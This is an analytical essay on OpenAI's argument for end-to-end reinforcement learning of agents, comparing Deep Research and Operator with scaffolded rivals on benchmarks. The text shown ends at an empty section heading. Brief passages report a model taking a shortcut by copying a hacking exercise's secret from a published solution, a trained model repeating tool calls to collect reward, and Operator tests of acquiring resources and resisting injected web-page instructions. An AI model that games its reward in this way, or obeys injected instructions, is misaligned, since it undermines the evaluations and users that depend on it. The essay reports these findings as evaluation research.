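# OpenAI's case for training agents end to end with reinforcement learning

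## Two ways to build an agent, and why OpenAI's staff prefer training

An agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter and reacting to the results. Developers can build one by writing a control program that divides the task into steps and calls a general-purpose model for some of them. Or they can train the model on whole tasks with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model makes many attempts and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. In the first half of 2025, OpenAI released four systems that it said had learned to act through RL: the Computer-Using Agent behind its browsing product Operator (January), the research assistant Deep Research (February), the reasoning model o3 with tools (April) and the coding model codex-1 (May). In interviews from those months, several OpenAI staff argued that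 training on whole tasks produces better agents than hand-written control programs do.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the basic cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it returns a tool call, the program executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final answer, and one request can involve hundreds of calls. The tool outputs are the agent's observations, and the full sequence of reasoning, tool calls and observations in one attempt is called a trajectory.

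Engineers call the prompts and code around the model a scaffold, or a harness. Scaffolds vary widely in how much of the agent's work they fix in advance, and a research question can illustrate the range. Lauren Reeder, a host of the podcast that published Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, wanted to buy a car and asked Deep Research when the next version would come out, given blog rumours and the manufacturer's past behaviour. The report suggested waiting a couple of months.

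A programmer could write a graph of steps for questions like this. One model call turns the question into three search queries, ordinary code fetches the top five pages for each, other model calls summarise the pages, and a final call merges the summaries into a report. If the searches return articles about the outgoing version of the car, the program will still summarise fifteen pages on the wrong subject, unless the programmer foresaw this and wrote a branch for it.

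A model trained on whole research tasks receives the question, a search tool and a way to open pages. If the first results are disappointing, it can search for the manufacturer's earlier launch dates or the new version's development name, and keep going until it has enough to answer, without anyone having written down the order of steps. When Reeder asked whether Deep Research had a graph behind it, Isa Fulford, who led the product with Josh Tobin, answered that the model drove all of it.

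The interviews mostly leave out a middle case, in which a developer puts a model with no training on the task into the same open loop and lets it choose its own searches. This is still a prompted agent, but without a fixed graph. Comparing a fixed graph with a trained agent therefore changes two things at once: the freedom to choose the next step and the training in how to choose it.

### What the training optimises

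Write τ for a trajectory, R(τ) for the score that a grader gives it, and π_θ for the model with its adjustable parameters θ. The grader is a program or another model that scores the attempt against a known answer, a test or a rubric. RL then looks for the parameters that maximise

J(θ) = E[R(τ)], with τ drawn from π_θ.

Training adjusts the model so that its own attempts score as high as possible on average. "End-to-end" means that τ covers the whole task and R depends on the result, so nobody has to grade the individual searches.

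A textbook way to climb towards this maximum is to follow the gradient

∇J(θ) = E[ Σ_t (R(τ) − b) ∇ log π_θ(a_t | h_t) ],

where a_t is the model's output at step t, h_t is everything in its prompt by then, and b is a baseline such as the average score on the same task. Every output in an above-average attempt becomes more likely, and every output in a below-average attempt becomes less likely. A conference talk published by AI Engineer (2025) describes the same procedure for one popular algorithm, GRPO: sample several responses, compute their rewards, and raise the likelihood of those that scored higher. OpenAI's own algorithm may differ in its details.

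The sum over t means that a reward at the end of an attempt also trains the decisions at the beginning. Suppose a model starts the car question by searching rumour blogs in half of its attempts and the manufacturer's launch history in the other half. The grader accepts the final answer in 20% of the attempts that began with blogs and in 60% of those that began with launch history. The average score is 0.4, so the attempts that began with launch history score 0.2 above it on average and the others 0.2 below. Training therefore makes the model more likely to search launch history first, even though the grader scores only the final answer.

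If a successful attempt contained a pointless detour, the same formula makes the detour more likely too. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has made this objection. *Notes on Dwarkesh-Karpathy* (2026), a listener's paraphrase of a podcast conversation, records his view that RL is a terrible and inefficient way to learn because it updates the whole trajectory, including wrong intermediate steps. Over enough attempts the detours should average out, since they turn up in failures at least as often as in successes. The objection is therefore mainly about inefficiency, because a single score at the end of a long task carries little information about which of a hundred steps contributed to it.

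RL also needs a model that sometimes succeeds. If every attempt scores zero, no attempt is better than the average and the gradient vanishes. Tobin gave a similar explanation for the timing of OpenAI's agents. He used an analogy from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, in which learning from unlabelled data is the cake, supervised learning is the frosting and RL is the cherries on top. Tobin told Sequoia Capital that researchers in 2015 and 2016 were trying to add the cherries before they had the cake, which pre-trained language models later supplied.

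In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects example trajectories and trains the model to reproduce them by maximising Σ_t log π_θ(a*_t | h*_t), where the stars mark the demonstrator's outputs and situations. This costs less per example than RL and gives a signal at every step, but the model only practises in situations that the demonstrator reached. If the demonstrator always chose good search terms, the examples don't show what to do after a bad one. In RL, the model also trains on its own bad searches. Fulford called Deep Research a fine-tuned version of o3, but "fine-tuned" here means further training in general. By Fulford's account, the team collected a set of hard browsing tasks for that training.

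### What stays outside the model

A trained agent still needs tools and some code to run them. Bolin explains that the Codex harness supplies a shell for running commands, a planning tool, and instructions on which folders the model may write to and when to ask permission. The harness also replaces a long history with a shorter one before the history exceeds the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can take in at once. ChatGPT agent, a later OpenAI product that merged Deep Research with Operator, was also trained with RL. According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, the model received a virtual computer with a text browser, a visual browser and a terminal.

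The harness and the training also depend on each other. Bolin told Turing Post, a newsletter, that the team makes sure the tooling "gets used in training", so that the model is already familiar with the tools when the product ships. This makes fair comparison difficult, because a trained model moved into a different harness may lose something it learned to rely on. Even Deep Research has a hand-designed step, in which it asks the user clarifying questions before it begins, because the team found that users rarely give enough detail in their first prompt.

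### The case Fulford and Tobin made

Fulford argued in February 2025 that research involves many things nobody can predict, because the right next step depends on what the last page contained. Fulford therefore doubted that anyone could write a script as flexible as the behavior a model learns while reacting to live web pages.

Tobin came to a similar view after a different approach failed at a startup, before returning to OpenAI. There, Tobin had built agents as graphs in which a human defined the overall sequence and some of the nodes were language models. This produced quick prototypes that broke down in real use, because the builders could not anticipate all the branches. Tobin also complained that, even in a perfectly drawn graph, the models at the nodes would often make poor decisions, because their developers had trained them on tasks that only resembled the decisions at hand. Tobin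 said that probably the number one lesson of machine learning is that "you get what you optimize for". By that reasoning, a team that can optimise directly for the outcome it wants should expect much better results than it would get from gluing together parts that nobody optimised for the whole.

This is a good argument for the direction of the effect, but it doesn't show how large the effect is. It also depends on the team being able to score the outcome. Tobin mentioned this condition in passing when he limited the method to uses for which one can define a reward function. The maxim that you get what you optimise for applies equally to a badly chosen score.

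In the same interview, Fulford and Tobin also acknowledged limits to training. Asked whether the many companies that prompt OpenAI's models should train instead, Fulford said that a graph makes a lot of sense for a specific and fairly predictable workflow, and that training suits tasks with many edge cases. Tobin would enforce hard rules, such as never touching a certain database, in human-written code rather than in the model. Withholding the permission in code makes a forbidden action impossible, whereas RL only makes it rarer.

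Fulford argued for the benefit of training by pointing to rival search products built without end-to-end training, which Fulford considered less flexible and less creative. But Fulford added that much of Deep Research's analytical skill came from o3, which the rivals did not have. Tobin said data quality was probably the biggest determinant of a model's quality. Fulford and Tobin were the people best placed to isolate the effect of end-to-end RL, but they described a product in which at least three things, the training method, the underlying model and the data, had improved together.

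### Compounding errors

Tobin added a numerical argument in May 2025 on the TWIML AI podcast episode *How OpenAI Builds AI Agents That Think and Act with Josh Tobin* (2025). According to ZenML's *Evolution of AI Agents*, he argued that if a model is right 90% of the time on any single step, its accuracy falls sharply over a ten-step process. If the steps are independent and one mistake ruins the task, the chance of success is 0.9^10, or about 35%.

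If the agent can notice and repair some of its mistakes, its chance of success becomes (p + (1 − p)r)^n, where p is the accuracy per step, r is the share of errors repaired and n is the number of steps. If p is 90% and r is 80%, each step ends well 98% of the time, and ten steps succeed about 82% of the time. The 80% repair rate is an illustrative figure, not one of Tobin's.

| Steps | 90% per step, no repair | 90% per step, four fifths of errors repaired |
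|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 98% |
| 5 | 59% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 82% |
| 20 | 12% | 67% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 36% |

Real errors are not independent. If an agent gets every step right on half of all questions and 80% of steps right on the other half, its average accuracy per step is still 90%, but it completes about 55% of ten-step tasks because the failures are concentrated in the harder half. The 35% estimate is therefore too low for a mixed set of questions like this. Dependence between errors can also lower the success rate, since one mistake can make it harder to recover. Tobin's example, in the same summary, was an agent that searches for the wrong term, gets irrelevant pages, and then either keeps following them or concludes that the user's question makes no sense.

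A bigger problem for the argument is that a scaffold can repair errors too. If a script catches nine in ten bad steps and reruns each of them once, with the usual 90% chance of success, per-step success rises to 98.1% and ten-step success to about 83%. That is slightly better than the agent in the table, without any training. The arithmetic supports error recovery, whether it comes from training or from a scaffold.

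Tobin would presumably reply with the example of the wrong search term. Rerunning the same query brings back the same pages, so the script helps only if its writer anticipated this failure and arranged for a different query. According to Tobin, an RL-trained agent has met such dead ends in training and was rewarded only when it found a way out. That seems right, but it comes back to Fulford's point about foresight. The middle case from earlier also still applies, since a prompted model in an open loop can propose a new search term too. Only an experiment can show how often it does so compared with the same model after training.

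### Noam Brown and the disappearing scaffold

In June 2025, Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher known for poker-playing programs and work on reasoning models, called harnesses a crutch on Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. He said that "the ideal harness is no harness" and predicted that much of what developers were then building would be "washed away by scale". This had recently happened to the elaborate systems that engineers built before reasoning models existed, which called GPT-4o many times to imitate reasoning. Once OpenAI had trained models to reason, they could answer the same questions without this scaffolding, which often made their results worse.

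Brown applied the principle to an informal test in which models play Pokémon, usually with plenty of supporting code. Brown wanted to run o3 without that code, knowing that it would not get very far, and then wait for better models. Brown was still happy to give a chess-playing model a tool that checks whether a move is legal, provided the model decides when to call it. Brown also conceded that scaffolds, and the routers that send easy questions to cheap models, were useful at the time, and advised developers to use them if they helped but not to spend six months building a scaffold.

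This claim is different from Tobin's. Tobin holds that a model optimised for a task beats one that is not, which could be true at any level of ability. Brown holds that models in general will become good enough to make most supporting code (the scaffold) pointless, even on tasks nobody trained them for. Comparing one base model with and without agent training would test Tobin's claim. Brown's would be supported if a newer model with no scaffold outperformed an older one with a good scaffold, though that result would not show whether task-specific training contributed.

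A year later, Brown stressed how much scaffolding could still get out of existing models. On No Priors' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), Brown said that recent models could think productively for weeks with a reasonably good scaffold. The main example was the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry, which an internal OpenAI model had disproved. Other people then got GPT-5.5, which was already publicly available, to produce the disproof by asking it for possible strategies and telling it to pursue a promising one. Brown thought a general-purpose scaffold could have automated this by listing strategies and investigating each in turn, for somewhere between $1,000 and $100,000. In a conversation published as The Transcript Desk's *A Single Number Doesn’t Make Sense Anymore*, Brown said that scaffolding could probably get existing models to write a thought-provoking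 novel, but would want to see "a pretty light scaffold" before counting that as general intelligence.

Part of this fits the 2025 prediction well. Brown expected the price of the Erdős result to fall by a factor of ten or a hundred with each new model, so any particular scaffold would still be useful only briefly. The scaffold Brown described is also mild, since it spends more computation on a problem but contains no knowledge of geometry. But Brown also said that nobody could have scaffolded GPT-3 into doing a week of useful work. On that view, better models make old scaffolds redundant but new ones more valuable, which is hard to reconcile with an ideal of no harness at all.

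Such scaffolds mostly add test-time compute, the computation a system uses while answering. Brown's 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, lists scaffolds and multi-agent methods alongside longer reasoning as ways to raise performance by using more compute. Independent results from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) support this. In March 2026 it reported that testing models with modest compute limits understates what they can do on cybersecurity tasks. Brown argued on No Priors that running a model five times and keeping the best answer will beat a single run, so a scaffold deserves credit only if it also beats the same model thinking for longer at the same cost. Trained agents need the same check, since Deep Research took five to thirty minutes to answer, far longer than an ordinary chatbot.

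## Deep Research: web research learned by trial and reward

OpenAI released Deep Research on February 2, 2025, as a ChatGPT feature that searches the web and writes a report with citations. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) credits end-to-end RL on hard browsing and reasoning tasks with teaching the model to plan a search, backtrack and react to what it finds. The launch scores were high, but the rival systems used different models, and some had no tools. Later work on open models gives better evidence of RL's effect because researchers measured the same model before and after RL.

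### How OpenAI trained it

The fullest account is OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), a safety report published three weeks after the launch. OpenAI started with an early version of o3, gave it a browser and a Python tool, and used RL to train it on new browsing datasets built for the purpose. The model learned to search, click, scroll and read files, to run calculations and plot graphs, and to combine information from many websites to find a single fact or write a long report.

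Some of the training tasks had a known answer. Others were open-ended and came with a rubric, a list of criteria that a good response should meet. A reasoning model graded each response against the answer or the rubric.

The system card does not give the RL algorithm, the number of tasks, the mix of known-answer and open-ended tasks, or the amount of computation. It also contains no ablation, an experiment that removes one ingredient to measure what it contributed. The most useful ablation would be to test the same early version of o3 with the browser and Python tool but without the browsing training.

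The missing details about the data matter because the team considered the data so important. When Sequoia Capital asked what set the product apart from two rivals also called Deep Research, Tobin cited the effort that went into the datasets and the underlying o-series models.

OpenAI also kept some protections outside the model, as Tobin recommends for hard rules. A web page can contain malicious instructions, and an agent that reads the page may follow them. In OpenAI's tests, mitigations that included extra safety training reduced the success rate of text attacks meant to change the agent's final answer from between 1.5% and 4% to at most 0.5%. OpenAI also prevents the agent from constructing arbitrary web addresses, so an attacker who fools it still cannot make it leak a user's password inside a link.

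*Introducing deep research* includes an example of the trained model at work. The task was to identify the nano-compound studied in a 2012 *Scientific Reports* conference paper that does not mention plasmons. Deep Research searched for nanoparticles in that journal and briefly considered carbon nanoparticles in caramel. It then found a conference paper on plasmonic crystals, had trouble loading a page, looked for a cached copy, and worked out that there were four such papers from a European materials science meeting. Later it tried a researcher's website, hoping to find a list. OpenAI hid the ending to protect the answer.

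### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of over 3,000 expert-level questions in more than 100 subjects. Deep Research answered 26.6% of them correctly, compared with 9.1% for o1, OpenAI's previous reasoning model. The next-best result in OpenAI's table was 13.0%, from o3-mini on the questions without images.

Deep Research could browse and run Python during the test. The deeplearning.ai newsletter article *Agents Go Deep* points out that o1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had no tools. The 17.5-point gap between o1 and Deep Research therefore reflects the combined effect of a newer base model, access to tools and the browsing training. OpenAI found the largest gains over o1 in chemistry, in the humanities and social sciences, and in mathematics. Looking things up should help less with mathematics than with the other subjects, so the stronger base model and the Python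 tool are more likely explanations for the gain there.

### GAIA and the agent that Deep Research overtook

GAIA is a fairer test of Tobin's argument, because the rival systems had tools too. Its questions require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, but have short answers that a program can check. One question in *GAIA* (2023) is which city the Vietnamese specimens described by Kuznetzov in Nedoshivina's 2010 paper ended up in.

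OpenAI compared Deep Research with an unnamed "previous SOTA" (state of the art), for which it reported four scores. *JoyAgent-JDGenie* (2025), a technical report on a different agent, lists the same four scores for h2oGPTe, a product of the software company H2O.ai.

| System | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h2oGPTe | 67.92 | 67.44 | 42.31 | 63.64 |
| Deep Research, one attempt | 74.29 | 69.06 | 47.60 | 67.36 |
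| Deep Research, 64 attempts combined | 78.66 | 73.21 | 58.03 | 72.57 |

h2oGPTe was a prompted agent, and a simple one. McKinney (2024), in *H2O.ai Tops GAIA Leaderboard*, describes a single agent built mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with minimal scaffolding, no fine-tuning and no fixed order of steps. McKinney even quotes Noam Brown's warning against spending six months on scaffolding. This is the middle case that the OpenAI interviews mostly left out, an untrained model in an open loop, and it came within four points of Deep Research.

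The public validation set has 165 questions, according to Princeton HAL's *GAIA Benchmark*, so Deep Research's four-point lead amounts to about six questions. More than half of that lead comes from Level 1, the easiest level, although end-to-end training should help most on long, unpredictable tasks. If each system had answered its own random sample of 165 questions, the standard error of the difference would be about five points. They answered the same questions, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but the lead could still be chance. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026), a company's paper on its own agent, reports that the agent scored 75.2% on the same questions and that even this was not significantly ahead of Deep Research.

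Two details favour Deep Research. h2oGPTe took a majority vote over three attempts, whereas Deep Research scored 67.36% with one. OpenAI also blocked several websites during the test because it found that GAIA's answers had leaked widely online, while McKinney mentions no such precaution.

Leaked answers can change scores by more than the gap between the two systems. In *SFR-DeepResearch*, Nguyen, Pandit and colleagues (2025) reran two open research agents with leaky sites blocked. On GAIA, WebSailor-32B scored 44.0% instead of the 53.2% its developers had reported, and WebShaper-32B scored 48.5% instead of 53.3%. Some of the drop may come from other differences in the setup. The problem looks smaller on HLE, where *SFR-DeepResearch* cites an estimate that at most 3.4% of questions are affected.

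Agents that browse well are especially prone to this problem. In hacking exercises where the model has to break into a system to find a secret string, OpenAI saw that the model sometimes found the string in a published solution instead. If training rewards only the final answer, looking up the string gets the same reward as breaking in, which is harder.

### Prompted agents at their best

Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, responded to the launch almost immediately with *Open-source DeepResearch* (2025), published on February 4. It presents Open Deep Research, a scaffold in which a general-purpose model writes its actions as code. With o1, the scaffold scored 55.2% on GAIA according to *JoyAgent-JDGenie*, twelve points below Deep Research. Because o1 was also the older model, this gap is ambiguous in the same way as the one on HLE.

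Later scaffolds closed the gap. *JoyAgent-JDGenie* lists 71.5% for Google's Langfun and 74.5% for MiroFlow, both built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released a few weeks after Deep Research. *From Inertia to Objectivity* (2026) reports 67.9% for its scaffold around GPT-4.1, a model that does not reason at length before answering. That is almost the same as Deep Research's score, although the scaffold did not use o3 and its builders did no training.

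These builders had more time than OpenAI and could adjust their prompts and tools using the public questions, while Deep Research was a product for writing reports. But tuning to public questions does not seem to be the whole explanation. In *H2O.ai tops the General AI Assistant test*, the company reports that h2oGPTe later scored 75% on GAIA's test set, whose answers are not public.

Anthropic made the best case for scaffolding in June 2025 with *How we built our multi agent research system*. In that system, a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 divides a question among subagents running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. The subagents search in parallel, each with its own context window, and send back condensed findings, according to a passage quoted by the developer Simon Willison. The system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal research test. This figure is relative, so if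 the single agent had scored 40%, the team would have scored about 76%. When asked to identify the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, the single agent searched slowly, one company at a time, and failed.

Anthropic says multiple agents work mainly because they use enough tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. In its analysis of results on BrowseComp, a test of finding hard-to-locate information, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised the total to 95%.

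Training may still matter a lot despite this result. If the models in such an analysis have all had similar training, differences in training cannot explain much of the variation. Training may also teach a model to use more tokens productively. The result supports Brown's point that any comparison should hold computation fixed. A single Opus 4 agent with the same token budget as the whole team would have been a stronger baseline.

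### The same model before and after RL

Nguyen and colleagues at Salesforce came closer to the experiment that OpenAI has not published. They took three open reasoning models, QwQ-32B, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, and trained them with RL on synthetic research tasks. The agents had a search engine, a page reader and a Python tool. The team did no supervised fine-tuning on example trajectories and no further pretraining before RL, so neither affects the comparison.

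For two of the models, the team also separated the effect of the scaffold from that of the training. The Qwen models tended to reason worse after the first step of a long conversation, so the new scaffold rewrote the history at every step as one long question, dropped the old reasoning, and repaired badly formatted tool calls. The scores below are for HLE and for FRAMES, which tests questions that require facts from several pages.

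| Model and test | Default conversation | New scaffold, no RL | New scaffold, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, FRAMES | 58.0 | 68.0 | 72.0 |
| QwQ-32B, HLE | 12.3 | 13.9 | 16.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, FRAMES | 52.5 | 58.8 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, HLE | 8.8 | 9.9 | 13.2 |

RL improved scores in all four rows. HLE has more than 2,100 text-only questions, so gains of 2.3 and 3.3 points there are unlikely to be luck. But on FRAMES, which depends more on searching, the scaffold helped more than RL did, adding ten points to QwQ-32B's score while RL added four. WebShaper-32B's results suggest the same. Its developers also started from QwQ-32B and used supervised fine-tuning followed by RL. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, it scored 69.4% on FRAMES and 12.2% on HLE, while QwQ-32B in the new scaffold, with no further training, scored 68.0% and 13.9%.

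On HLE, gpt-oss-20b rose from 17.3% to 28.7%, slightly above Deep Research's 26.6%, though on the text-only questions. OpenAI measured the starting score in a different setup, so the 11.4-point gain reflects differences in scaffold as well as training. Moonshot AI's Kimi-Researcher, another agent trained with end-to-end RL, scored 26.9%.

These models were small and their training was modest, and OpenAI may have gained much more from RL with o3. Results on Nguyen and colleagues' training questions offer some evidence of this. OpenAI's Deep Research answered just under 65% of the short questions, while the team's best baseline agent answered less than 40%. The team generated the questions itself, so leaked answers are unlikely to explain the gap, but here too the base models differed.

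The same experiments show how much depends on details that OpenAI has kept to itself. In the formula from the previous section, every step of an attempt receives the same credit, so an attempt with forty tool calls counts ten times as much as one with four. When Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way, the model learned to repeat identical tool calls, and its scores fell. They fixed this by dividing the credit by the length of the attempt:

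A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / (std(r) · T_i)

Here r_i is the reward for attempt i, T_i is the number of steps in that attempt, and the mean and standard deviation are over all attempts at the same question. Each attempt now has the same total weight regardless of length. With this change the model still learned to call tools somewhat more often than before, and its scores rose.

### Rewards for open-ended reports

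A research report has no answer key, which makes it hard to score for RL. On Latent Space, Brown called Deep Research an existence proof that reasoning models can succeed where rewards are not easily verifiable. Brown was responding to researchers who doubted that the methods would work outside mathematics and coding. When a host asked whether users can tell a good report from one that only looks good, Brown thought they could, and said that models will improve wherever there is some measure of success, even a subjective one.

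Jason Wei, whom OpenAI lists among Deep Research's foundational contributors, has proposed a "verifier's law" that seems to contradict this view. Wing VC's *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify* summarises the law as the claim that the ease of training AI on a task is roughly proportional to how verifiable the task is. The two views are compatible if verifiability is a matter of degree and rubrics can increase it.

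For the previous section's question about when a new version of a car will come out, a rubric might require the report to give the dates of earlier launches, label rumours as rumours, commit to a range of dates and cite a source for each claim. A grader can check each criterion separately. A report that meets three of the four scores 0.75, and if the average attempt scores 0.5, training makes that report more likely. Deep Research is therefore an example of RL on work that someone has broken into checkable parts, and it does not show that RL works when nobody can say what a good result would contain.

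The published scores are also weak evidence of how well Deep Research writes reports, because HLE and GAIA questions have short answers. Nguyen and colleagues rewarded reports for factual accuracy, following instructions, writing and citations, but tested their agents only on short-answer questions. Deep Research could have learned to search from tasks with known answers and gotten most of its writing ability from o3.

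To test longer work, OpenAI used an internal set of expert-level tasks. It said domain experts judged that Deep Research had automated hours of difficult investigation. The pass rate rose as OpenAI allowed more tool calls, but the chart in *Introducing deep research* only goes up to 20%, so most of the tasks were still too hard.

OpenAI also acknowledged that Deep Research could struggle to tell authoritative information from rumours and often failed to convey uncertainty. These are serious faults in a research assistant, and a grader could easily miss them. A report that confidently repeats a rumour may satisfy every item in a rubric that does not check for rumours.

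Training on tasks with known answers can also reward guessing. Nguyen and colleagues gave one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, so a wrong guess scored no worse than declining to answer. OpenAI has not said whether its grader penalised wrong answers. In a test of social bias, however, Deep Research was reluctant to choose "unknown" and got only 63% of the deliberately ambiguous questions right. The older o1-preview had the same tendency, so the browsing training is probably not the only cause.

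### Since the launch

OpenAI has changed the product several times. In April 2025 it added a cheaper version based on o4-mini, and in February 2026 it let users connect other apps and restrict searches to trusted sites. The launch scores apply only to the original model based on o3.

General-purpose models soon passed that model on HLE. Nguyen and colleagues list GPT-5 at 35.2% and GPT-5 Pro at 42.0%. The GAIA organisers have closed the leaderboard for the public validation questions because it was no longer informative. On the hidden test set, the top entry in June 2026 answered 281 of 301 questions correctly, or 93.4%, slightly above the 92% that McKinney gives for humans. Its maker describes it in *CustomGPT.ai Reaches #1 on GAIA with a Provider-Agnostic Agent Harness* (2026) as a scaffold that does not depend on any one company's models.

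## The Computer-Using Agent behind Operator

On January 23, 2025, ten days before Deep Research, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses its own browser for tasks such as ordering groceries or booking a table. The model behind it, the Computer-Using Agent (CUA), receives the screen as an image and acts through a virtual mouse and keyboard. At launch, it clearly outperformed earlier systems on desktop tasks and roughly matched the best specialised agents on web tasks. OpenAI has not separated the effect of RL from the rest of CUA's training, but two later projects with open models did so for similar agents, and both found large gains from RL.

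### From screenshot to click

OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes the usual agent loop, with a new screenshot as the observation at each step. The model reasons in text about the next step, using the current screenshot and past screenshots and actions, then outputs an action such as clicking, scrolling or typing.

One of OpenAI's test prompts asked for a London concert hall that seats 150 people, for a whole day in February, at under £90 an hour, with parking and wheelchair access. The first screenshot would show the venue site's home page. The model might click on the search box, type "London" and get a page of halls that are too small. It then has to find and set the capacity and price filters, and check in the next screenshot that the list has changed. If a pop-up covers the page, the model has to detect it in the image and close it. The loop ends when the model decides it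 has finished or needs the user, for example to enter a password.

This interface works with almost any software that people can use and needs no special connection to it, but it requires a long chain of small actions. A program with access to the venue database could answer with a single query, while CUA may need dozens of clicks, any of which can miss.

### Imitation first, then RL

According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), supervised learning taught CUA to read screens and click accurately on buttons and menus, and RL added reasoning, error correction and the ability to adapt to unexpected events. The training data included demonstrations of people solving tasks on a computer.

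This order makes sense, because RL needs some successes to learn from, and a model that cannot click a button never completes a booking. OpenAI faced a similar problem years earlier with World of Bits, a project to train agents to use the web with a keyboard and mouse. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality* quotes the project's 2017 paper, which concluded that the gap between agents and humans "remains large". Casey Chu, who worked on Operator, told Sequoia Capital that the team spent two or three years getting the model good enough at basic tasks for RL to work. Chu attributed the change since 2017 to scale, roughly guessing that computation had increased 100,000 times.

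CUA is therefore a less pure example of reinforcement learning (RL) than the interviews about Deep Research might suggest. The system card gives no score for the model after supervised learning alone, so it does not show how much RL improved performance.

### The launch scores

OpenAI tested CUA on three benchmarks. In OSWorld, the agent performs tasks on a complete desktop system, such as downloading a course's lecture slides into a folder. WebArena uses offline imitations of shopping sites, forums and other websites, and WebVoyager uses live sites such as Amazon and Google Maps.

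| Benchmark | CUA | Previous best, general interface | Previous best, specialised web agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 38.1% | 22.0% | – | 72.4% |
| WebArena | 58.1% | 36.2% | 57.1% | 78.2% |
| WebVoyager | 87.0% | 56.0% | 87.0% | – |

On web tasks, CUA beat earlier systems that used a general interface by more than 20 points, but it only matched agents built for browsing. These results are good evidence that one interface can replace specialised ones, but weak evidence that CUA's training made web agents more successful.

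The WebArena score also depended partly on a scaffold. OpenAI's *CUA eval extra information* (2025) reproduces the prompts, which include handwritten tips for individual sites. The tips for the shop's administration page explain which menu produces reports and warn that one element looks like a dropdown but isn't. On WebVoyager the model got no tips, but OpenAI removed 35 broken tasks and warned that results from different dates "may not be directly comparable". For OSWorld, OpenAI moved the dock from the left side to the right because this slightly improved performance.

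The OSWorld lead is more impressive. The benchmark has 369 tasks, so 16 points is about 59 tasks, far too many to be luck. But OSWorld-Verified, a revision released in July 2025, fixed more than 300 faults in the tasks, according to gentic.news' *GPT-5.5*. *ComputerRL* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists scores on both versions. CUA drops from 38.1% on the original to 31.3% on the revision, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released a month after CUA, rises from 28.0% to 35.8% and overtakes it. Changes in the test setup may explain part of this, but a ten-point lead that depends on the version of the test is weak evidence about training methods.

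OpenAI also found that CUA's OSWorld score rose when it allowed more steps. Some of the increase comes from tasks that were impossible under a lower limit, since an agent limited to 15 steps must fail a task that takes at least 20 actions. A higher limit also gives an agent time to undo a wrong click, which matters because errors compound over long tasks. We can't tell from the increase alone how much came from correcting errors, since a slow but accurate agent would benefit too. A fair comparison would give rival agents CUA's default limit of 200 steps.

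### What the training left undone

OpenAI also published a few trials with ten attempts each. CUA succeeded every time at adding a shopping list to the Todoist app and at building a Spotify playlist. On the concert hall search, it succeeded eight times when the prompt spelled out the booking hours and suggested checking the filters section, and three times when it did not. With so few attempts, a difference this large would turn up by chance about 7% of the time. But the direction is plausible, and end-to-end training was supposed to make hints like the one about the filters unnecessary.

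CUA succeeded four times out of ten in an online HTML editor. OpenAI explained that the model struggles with interfaces it has rarely used in training and edits text imprecisely. RL had apparently taught it more about using familiar software than about exploring unknown software.

The system card also describes tests of whether Operator could acquire resources on its own. OpenAI repeated the tasks with the same model but more detailed prompts, designed to work around its weaknesses. Its success rate rose from 0% to 90% at loading a packaged piece of software and launching a server, and from 20% to 80% at setting up a simple relay for OpenAI's models. On the hardest version of the relay task, it stayed at 0%.

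Some failures came from the interface. When Operator had to copy a long random string, such as an access key, it almost always read the characters off the screen and retyped them, with mistakes, even though copy and paste was available. It created a Bitcoin wallet in 10% of attempts, compared with 86% for plain GPT-4o in the original test, which did not require using a desktop.

Mistakes also do more harm when an agent can act. Before OpenAI added safeguards, the model made 13 errors on 100 typical prompts, five of them hard to reverse or potentially serious. One was a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI trained the model to ask before it completes a purchase or sends an email, and estimates that these confirmations cut the risk by about 90%.

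### The switch to o3

In May 2025 OpenAI replaced the GPT-4o-based model in Operator with one based on o3. VentureBeat's *OpenAI updates Operator to o3* (2025) reports these scores:

| Benchmark | GPT-4o-based Operator | o3-based Operator |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 38.1 | 42.9 |
| WebArena | 48.1 | 62.9 |
| GAIA | 12.3 | 62.2 |

The older model's WebArena score is ten points lower than the one OpenAI published in January. This could be a typo, or OpenAI may have rerun the test without the tips for each site. The gain over the January score is under five points. On OSWorld, OpenAI thought the real gain was closer to 20 points but was hidden by faults in the automatic grading.

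The new Operator's large gain on GAIA brought it within about five points of Deep Research. The gain probably came more from o3's strength in research and reasoning than from better clicking.

In an addendum to the o3 system card, OpenAI (2025) describes the new model as o3 with "minimal additional training" and says it reused the earlier CUA's datasets and techniques to protect against risks such as malicious instructions on web pages. The gains therefore most likely came from the stronger base model. But o3 had already learned to use tools through RL, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the base model from that of RL. At most, it suggests that RL on other tasks helps a model operate a browser.

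### Open models, stage by stage

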